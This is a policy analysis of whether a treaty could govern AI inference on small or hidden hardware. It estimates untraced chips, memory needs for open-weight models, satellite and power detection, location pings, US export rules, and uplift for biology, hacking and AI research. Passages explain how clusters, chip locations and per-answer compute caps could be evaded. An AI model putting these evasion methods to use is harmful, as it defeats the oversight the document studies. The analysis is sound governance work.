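Chips that nobody smuggled can also be hard to find. *How to Catch a GPU* starts from an Epoch AI count of 20.2 million AI chips. Researchers had traced 15.7 million to their owners, but had identified the buildings for only 15 per cent. A verifier who knows the owner can demand an inventory, but still has to check that the owner has listed every building.

Of the 4.5 million chips without a traced owner, about 1.1 million are in China. The other 3.4 million belong to small companies and unknown buyers. With more work, researchers could probably trace most of these. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that around a million would remain unexplained, and uses that number as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

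Such data contain little about clusters below a threshold, because a small site employs fewer people and leaves fewer permits and sales records than a large one. The count may list a company as the owner of 1,000 chips without showing whether it keeps them in one room or in 63 offices with 16 or fewer chips each. Under MIRI's draft, the single room would need registration, but the offices might not if they did not work together.

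Military sites are the hardest group to measure, because governments seldom publish how many AI chips their armed forces and intelligence agencies use. An exemption for 1 per cent of the world's capacity would cover about 440,000 H100-equivalents, two-thirds of the central estimate for smuggled chips. Negotiators could keep the exemption from growing by limiting it to a fixed number of chips instead of covering every site that a government calls military.

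### Chips from factories outside the agreement

Which factories fall outside the controls depends on which countries take part. Every Chinese factory is outside American export controls. A treaty that included China would cover those factories, but China might not declare all their output.

Epoch AI's figures imply a rough ceiling of a million H100-equivalents on what Chinese factories had produced by the end of 2025. Alleged smuggling cases involve almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself by then, so that combined amount was about 1.2 million. About 220,000 of the 1.2 million came from H20s, the weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The remaining million also includes other foreign chips that China bought, so its factories produced less than that.

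Legal purchases may have increased since then. BISI notes that in December 2025 the United States said it would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a more powerful chip than the H20. Chinese chipmakers can also still buy much of the machinery they need. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment despite the restrictions, and that weak checks after a sale help its factories keep restricted machines running.

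A secret chip factory is a smaller worry for now. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* judges that nobody could build a covert factory for leading AI chips today. Less advanced chips would be easier to make in secret, and they may be good enough for inference. But a factory for them would still be larger and easier to find than the clusters that used its chips.

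### How much memory a model needs

Whether a group of chips can run a model at all depends mainly on memory:

memory needed = number of weights × bytes per weight + working memory.

Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes. Operators can round the weights to 8 or 4 bits, so each takes one byte or half a byte. This loses some accuracy, and the loss usually grows quickly below 4 bits.

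The working memory mostly holds numbers the model has already calculated for earlier parts of a conversation, so that it does not have to recalculate them for every new token. For Llama 3.1 70B, a typical model with 70 billion weights, these numbers take up about a third of a megabyte per token, so a 100,000-token conversation, about the length of a novel, would need 33 gigabytes in addition to the weights.

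The table shows the memory that the weights alone would take. The size of Amazon Ergo, an open-weight model released on 1 December, comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

| Model | Weights | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | H100s needed at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 70 GB | 35 GB | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 GB | 203 GB | 3 |
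| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 1,100 GB | 550 GB | 7 |
| Invented example | 2 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 13 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | 18 |

The 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered have 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 1,280 in total. They could hold the two-trillion-weight model, which takes up 1,000 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, and have 280 left over. If that model used as much working memory per token as Llama 3.1 70B, the remaining 280 gigabytes would hold about 850,000 tokens of conversation. A larger model might need more per token, though many recent designs need less.

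Ergo would fit on these chips even at 8 bits. At 4 bits it needs only seven H100s, which would cost about $220,000 at the price MIRI cites. K3.1 Pro at 4 bits narrowly exceeds the draft's memory limit, so its operator would have to register. Rounding it to 3 bits would bring it down to 1,050 gigabytes, below the limit, with some loss of quality.

MIRI chose its memory limit with training in mind, and the limit happens to be very close to the size of today's largest open model. A treaty meant to stop inference with that model would need a much lower limit.

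### What a home computer can run

Memory also limits speed. When a machine serves one user, it must read every weight it uses from memory each time it produces a token. The highest possible speed is therefore

tokens per second = memory speed ÷ size of the weights used per token.

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory and can read from it at about 1,800 gigabytes a second. A model with 30 billion weights takes 15 gigabytes at 4 bits per weight, so the card could produce up to 120 tokens a second, much faster than anyone reads. Llama 3.1 70B at 4 bits is slightly too big for one card, but two cards could hold half each and produce about 50 tokens a second. An ordinary desktop computer with 128 gigabytes of memory could hold the whole model, but it reads from memory at only about 90 gigabytes a second, so it would produce fewer than three tokens a second.

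Large models that use only some of their weights for each token can run faster than their size suggests. Ergo uses 55 billion weights per token, or 27.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of fast memory for about $9,500. Two of these could hold Ergo and produce up to 30 tokens a second. Three would have enough memory for K3.1 Pro at 4 bits. These are theoretical limits, and real software is slower, but a small business or a determined hobbyist could still run very large models on such computers.

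Most people own much weaker machines. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough to run on a single top gaming card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. Toner more cautiously estimates that abilities reach gaming chips in a couple of years. The delay depends on the task, because small models are further behind on some abilities than on others. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.

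Some useful models need even less hardware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model running on the phone, with no signal. A regulator could not observe this use without access to the phone.

Consumer hardware may also be the largest group by number. Manufacturers sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, most of them far less powerful than an RTX 5090. By Baker and colleagues' figures, 10 million high-end gaming cards would have the computing power of 3.3 million H100s, five times the central estimate for smuggling. The cards' owners are scattered, and slow links between homes would prevent most of the cards from working together on one large model, but each card could run a small model on its own.

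Scher and Thiergart think a verifier probably cannot cover all this hardware, though they add that slow inference may still limit the harm. Two Apple computers running Ergo at 30 tokens a second would take more than a year to generate a billion tokens, but less than six minutes to generate 10,000.

### How far open models trail

An owner of ungoverned hardware also needs a model worth running. Few people can train or steal one, so the quality of open-weight models largely determines what ungoverned hardware can do.

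Raschka measures the delay with an index that scores models on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day a public closed model reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

The delay changes from day to day. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the delay grew by a day each day for the remaining 29 days of the comparison. Measuring it at release therefore makes open models look closer than they usually are. The table gives Raschka's figures for several releases.

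| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Other measures give similar results. Based on the length of software tasks that models can complete, Mozilla estimates a delay of about 4.4 months. It also cites an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index. In hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a longer gap for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that led the open models on Epoch AI's cyber index. These figures exclude models that companies keep private, so open models may trail the best existing systems by more.

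The short delay applies only to someone with the hardware for a very large model. At 4 bits, K3.1 Pro would need 44 RTX 5090s. A small organisation with a modest cluster might therefore run models that trail the best public ones by two to six months, while someone with a single gaming card might wait closer to a year. A treaty that left only consumer machines uncovered would lengthen the delay but not make it permanent.

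### Finding hidden sites

*How to Catch a GPU* divides closing the gap into three tasks: keeping registered chips within the rules, registering new chips, and finding existing undeclared chips. It predicts that the third will fail first as smaller clusters become dangerous.

Satellites detect data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. The table shows how this evidence disappears for smaller data centres. The bottom row extends the calculation to MIRI's limit, again assuming one kilowatt per H100.

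| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling towers or water chillers, unusual for such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |
| 16 | 16 kW | Nothing distinctive |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of cooling towers beside a small building stands out. A program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Four is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with the difference in cooling equipment between larger and smaller sites.

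Electricity records have the same weakness. A data centre draws steady power day and night, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines. The United States has at least 137 large cryptocurrency mines, some of which use as much as 500 megawatts. A verifier looking for a 100-kilowatt AI cluster would have to pick it out from millions of medium-sized commercial customers. A 16-kilowatt cluster uses about as much power as two home chargers for electric cars.

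All this assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the chips. A state could put them inside an existing factory or connect them to a private power station. If it did, *How to Catch a GPU* cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites can search without the state's permission, but aircraft need access to its airspace and electricity checks need help from its power companies. A state hiding a site could refuse both.

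Informants could help at any size, but a cluster of 16 chips may need only one or two people to run it. To find clusters this small, a verifier would have to rely mostly on records of who bought the chips.

### Following chips from the factory

Inspectors could build such records for new chips by following each one from the factory, through packaging and shipping, to a registered building. Thieves could steal a few chips in transit more easily than a large number. If the system failed, governments could stop production at the few factories involved.

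Tracking would not recover chips already sold, but their share of total capacity would shrink quickly. If capacity kept growing 3.3-fold a year, chips made before tracking began would make up 30 per cent of it after one year and 9 per cent after two. Growth may be slowing, however. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew at that rate, old chips would still make up 16 per cent of it after two years. Up to 44 million H100-equivalents of old chips would remain, less any that had worn out.

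Regulators would then need to know whether chips stayed where they were supposed to be. A common proposal is to time a signal, or ping. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the computer measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres and the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. From Singapore, that distance covers much of Malaysia but does not reach mainland China.

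An owner can delay a chip's reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. To fake a nearby location, the owner would have to copy the chip's key to another device. Smugglers could also disconnect the chip. The regulator would notice that it had stopped replying, but would not know where it was unless the chip also needed a licence to keep working. Even with a correct location, the regulator would not know which model the chip was running.

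*Tracking AI Chips*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, calls location verification a key proposal for enforcing export controls. Physical inspections could support it, and would be more useful if unannounced. Smugglers in the Super Micro case are accused of using dummy equipment, which suggests that inspectors should also test whether each machine works, since counting boxes and checking serial numbers may not be enough.

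### Where American law stands

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would be the first American law to require such checks on exported chips. According to Newsroom America, exporters could comply with the draft through inspections, company statements or pings, with pings the most demanding option. The Commerce Department would choose among these methods.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", but only as far as practicable. Rehman objects that it allows "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced, so an owner could move equipment before the inspectors came. As of 8 December, the House's annual defence bill included the act and two other bills on exports of chips and chipmaking machines. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch,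 Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days.

A Chinese company barred from buying advanced chips could instead rent them in another country and use them over the internet, though this gap has already narrowed. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out this arrangement, which was generally legal. The chips may be in a known building with a known owner, but the regulator may not know who is using them.

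On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule intended to bring remote access into line with its controls on physical shipments, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule took effect four days later. Its text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply "significant volumes of compute" to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these countries include China, and that a subsidiary elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent company is in Macau or an embargoed country.

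Data centres and exporters must investigate their customers, including indirect owners. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the department considers likely smuggling routes. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticises the department for not giving evidence for each country on the list. It also notes that the remote-access requirement applies when a company knows whom the chips will serve, so hidden ownership could be a way around it.

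The Bureau of Industry and Security says the restrictions are meant to stop foreign companies from using American chips to train advanced models. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media, but it does not list the models a data centre may run. A customer who rents too little computing to count as "significant" could still run a large open-weight model, because one copy of Ergo needs only seven H100s.

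The licence requirement also covers only overseas data centres. In May the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, warned that restricting only overseas rentals would encourage Chinese companies to rent from data centres inside the United States. It favoured a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate both kinds of rental, and make cloud companies check their buyers and end users.

The new rule and the Chip Security Act both cover chips that leave the country. Yet 72 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Neither measure would require the owners of those chips to register them or report which models they run.

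## How much a small amount of inference can do

Someone who wants help with a weapon may need only a few hundred good answers, while replacing a country's office workers would take billions of answers a day. Hardware not covered by an agreement could easily supply a few hundred answers, so its importance depends on which harm the negotiators want to prevent.

### Output from a desk, a rack and a data centre

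Two linked Apple desktop computers could run Amazon Ergo at up to 30 tokens a second, or 2.6 million a day.

Sixteen H100s can do much more because they serve many conversations at once. Each time the chips read through the weights, they can produce one token for every conversation in progress. With Ergo loaded, they have 730 gigabytes left for working memory. Suppose they run agents, which are copies of the model that each work through a task in many steps. If each agent needs 3.3 gigabytes, which holds 10,000 tokens of text for Llama 3.1 70B and more for many recent designs, the chips have room for about 220 agents. An H100 can read its entire memory in about 24 milliseconds, so each agent could produce about 42 tokens a second.

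| Hardware | Agents running at once | Tokens a day |
|---|---|---|
| Two linked desktop computers | 1 | 2.6 million |
| 16 H100s | 220 | 800 million |
| 10,000 H100s | 138,000 | 500 billion |

These are upper limits calculated from memory size and speed, and real systems fall well short of them. The number of agents also depends heavily on how much each one keeps in its working memory. If each kept the equivalent of a novel, which takes 33 gigabytes, the 16 H100s could run only 22 agents.

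### Biology

The best public evidence on whether AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. The only training either group received was in laboratory safety and how to use AI.

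Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. So few people succeeded that the trial could not rule out a moderate effect in either direction. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of those differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues later pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

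The AI group also got further before failing, with a larger share completing 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But the models often suggested wrong genetic sequences and materials, and participants in both groups rated YouTube their most useful source.

Participants with AI used very little inference. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or about 900 over the 39 sessions. If each answer were 1,000 tokens long, the two desktop computers could generate all of one person's answers in about eight hours. A rule that covered only large data centres would therefore not stop this kind of use once someone had a suitable model.

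For the models of mid-2025, the trial supports critics of exclusion who argue that materials and practical skill are bigger obstacles than information, and that governments should guard those. It is much weaker evidence about today, because people can now run models on their own hardware that are better than those in the trial. The participants were also beginners working alone, and a trained biologist might ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. If a trial of newer models found a large benefit, the case for keeping such models off unregistered machines would be much stronger, because 900 prompts are too few for any limit on the volume of inference to catch.

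### Hacking

A cyberattack usually needs a flaw in some software and a way to exploit it. Anthropic considered its Claude Mythos Preview model too dangerous to release widely, so in April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviews the public evidence on the model's ability to find flaws and to exploit them.

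Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests into one index and found that the model was roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations rose to 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily checked program that AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

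AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model did significantly better than earlier models in tests of carrying out a whole attack on a simulated network. On one network, it succeeded in three of ten attempts, while every other model tested failed all ten. But as Quinn reported for the news site Digit, AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

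These tests allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. By the figures in the table, 16 H100s could generate enough tokens for eight attempts a day. The two desktop computers would take 39 days for one attempt if they had to generate every token, but agents usually read far more text than they generate, and computers process that input much faster. Each successful attack with Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $42, enough to rent one H100 for 21 hours at $2 an hour.

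Open-weight models already have some of these skills. The security company AISLE says even some small ones can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic used to show what Mythos Preview could do. Recognising a flaw is only part of an attack, but by November K3.1 Pro could match Mythos 5, a slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview, at completing whole simulated attacks.

A threshold of thousands of chips would miss a single attack but would still limit a large campaign, since 10,000 H100s could support 5,000 of these attempts a day. Neither hardware controls nor model controls stop individual attacks that use models already in circulation. For those, the evidence favours the resilience that Toner and others recommend. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, organisations would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful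 attacks.

### Mass influence and replacing workers

A mass propaganda campaign can run on little hardware. Holding a 2,000-token conversation with each of a million people every day would take 2 billion tokens a day, which 40 H100s could produce. Two desktop computers could write 26,000 short posts a day, at 100 tokens each. An agreement that covers only large data centres would not apply to either operation.

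The campaign would also need accounts, an audience and a way around the defences of social media companies. Those companies can look for coordinated accounts without knowing which chip generated the messages. Based on this calculation, defences outside the AI supply chain seem more useful against text campaigns than either kind of hardware control. Video takes far more computing, so limits on hardware would restrict it more.

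Replacing workers is different because the agents have to keep running. If one agent could do one person's job, which is a generous assumption today, replacing a million workers would take about 73,000 H100s. If each agent needed 100 times as much computing to do the job well, the total would rise to 7.3 million, or about a sixth of the world's AI computing capacity.

That much hardware would be hard to hide, and using it would mean giving up other valuable work. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Rules for large sites are therefore well suited to governing this use of AI, and a government could slow it without finding every small cluster.

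### AI that speeds up AI research

MIRI's draft treaty allows existing models to keep running, partly because running the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance superintelligence much. Several groups have since tried to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development.

The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a research organisation that tests AI abilities, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

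The doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how researchers analyse the tests, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Most of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear right answers. Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

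Anthropic stated that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used standard economic models to infer that, if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

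Anthropic has also set a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause of the speedup. Anthropic said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks the company already has.

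The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew the strongest conclusion from METR's figures. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4 per cent. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

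Google DeepMind's evidence is mixed. In October 2026 the company reported no significant acceleration in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. A month later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, since AI could be doing much of the work while the work gets harder. The October report deserves more weight because it measured progress, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general opinion in an interview.

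Given this evidence, MIRI's assumption is unsafe to rely on for the best closed models, even if the exact figure for the speed-up at Anthropic is wrong. However, the evidence does not show that a small hidden cluster could do the same research.

AI research needs computing for experiments as well as for the agents that design them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

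software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45.

If AI quadruples the labour and research computing stays the same, progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. If research computing also quadruples, progress becomes four times as fast. METR had ruled out faster growth in training computing as the explanation for Anthropic's acceleration, but Tadepalli argues that the company probably expanded its computing for experiments too. If so, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

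By the same formula, a group with a hundredth of a laboratory's research computing would need 43 times as much research labour to keep up, and its agents would compete with its experiments for chips. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a rough guess by the forecaster Peter Wildeford that AI companies use their models with about 10,000 times as much computing as ordinary users do.

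For AI research, the evidence supports overseeing large sites, where most of the danger would arise. Tadepalli also concludes that rules should restrict research computing. A list of approved models would help less, because a laboratory could use an approved model to design the next one. A verifier would have to check what the agents were working on, or limit how much computing they and their experiments could use.

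### More computing for each answer

Reasoning models showed that a user can often get better answers from the same weights by using more compute on each problem. One way is to make many attempts.

Repeated attempts help most when there is a way to identify which one worked. Suppose a model solves a hacking problem in 1 per cent of attempts, and the attacker can test each result automatically. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. At a million tokens each, the 300 attempts would take 16 H100s about nine hours and the two desktop computers nearly four months.

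In biology, checking an answer may take weeks of laboratory work, so making 300 attempts would be far harder. This is one reason to expect extra inference to increase the danger from hacking sooner than the danger from biological weapons.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) gives a range around the earlier rule of thumb. It estimates that ten times as much inference can improve a model about as much as 3 to 10 times as much initial training. But a weak model may stop benefiting early. In AISI's simulated network attacks, the older model GPT-4o stopped improving well before it had used 10 million tokens, while newer models were allowed 100 million.

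If inference takes 100 times as much computing per task, the same chips can do only a hundredth as many tasks, which makes stolen or downloaded weights less valuable for large-scale uses. But Ord adds that someone who wants only a few excellent answers, such as information about how to obtain chemical or biological weapons, can still supply the extra computing. This makes more models good enough for that purpose, including older ones that nobody considered dangerous at release.

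A rule that checks only a model's identity doesn't account for how many attempts a user makes. Suppose testers give a model one attempt at each hacking problem, see it succeed 1 per cent of the time, and approve it. A user who makes 300 attempts at a problem has a 95 per cent chance of success with the same model, and its fingerprint will still match the registry. Testers can reduce this gap by using as much computing on each problem as a determined user would. For an open-weight model, that means guessing how much computing anyone might use in the years after release.

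On governed hardware, a regulator could also limit the amount of computing used for inference. The Oxford group's inference plans can cap the computing for each answer, and a cap on the speed of a whole cluster would slow the largest efforts. But a user could split one problem across thousands of ordinary requests, perhaps from several accounts. To enforce a limit on each problem, the verifier would have to work out which requests belonged together, which would require learning more about what people were asking.
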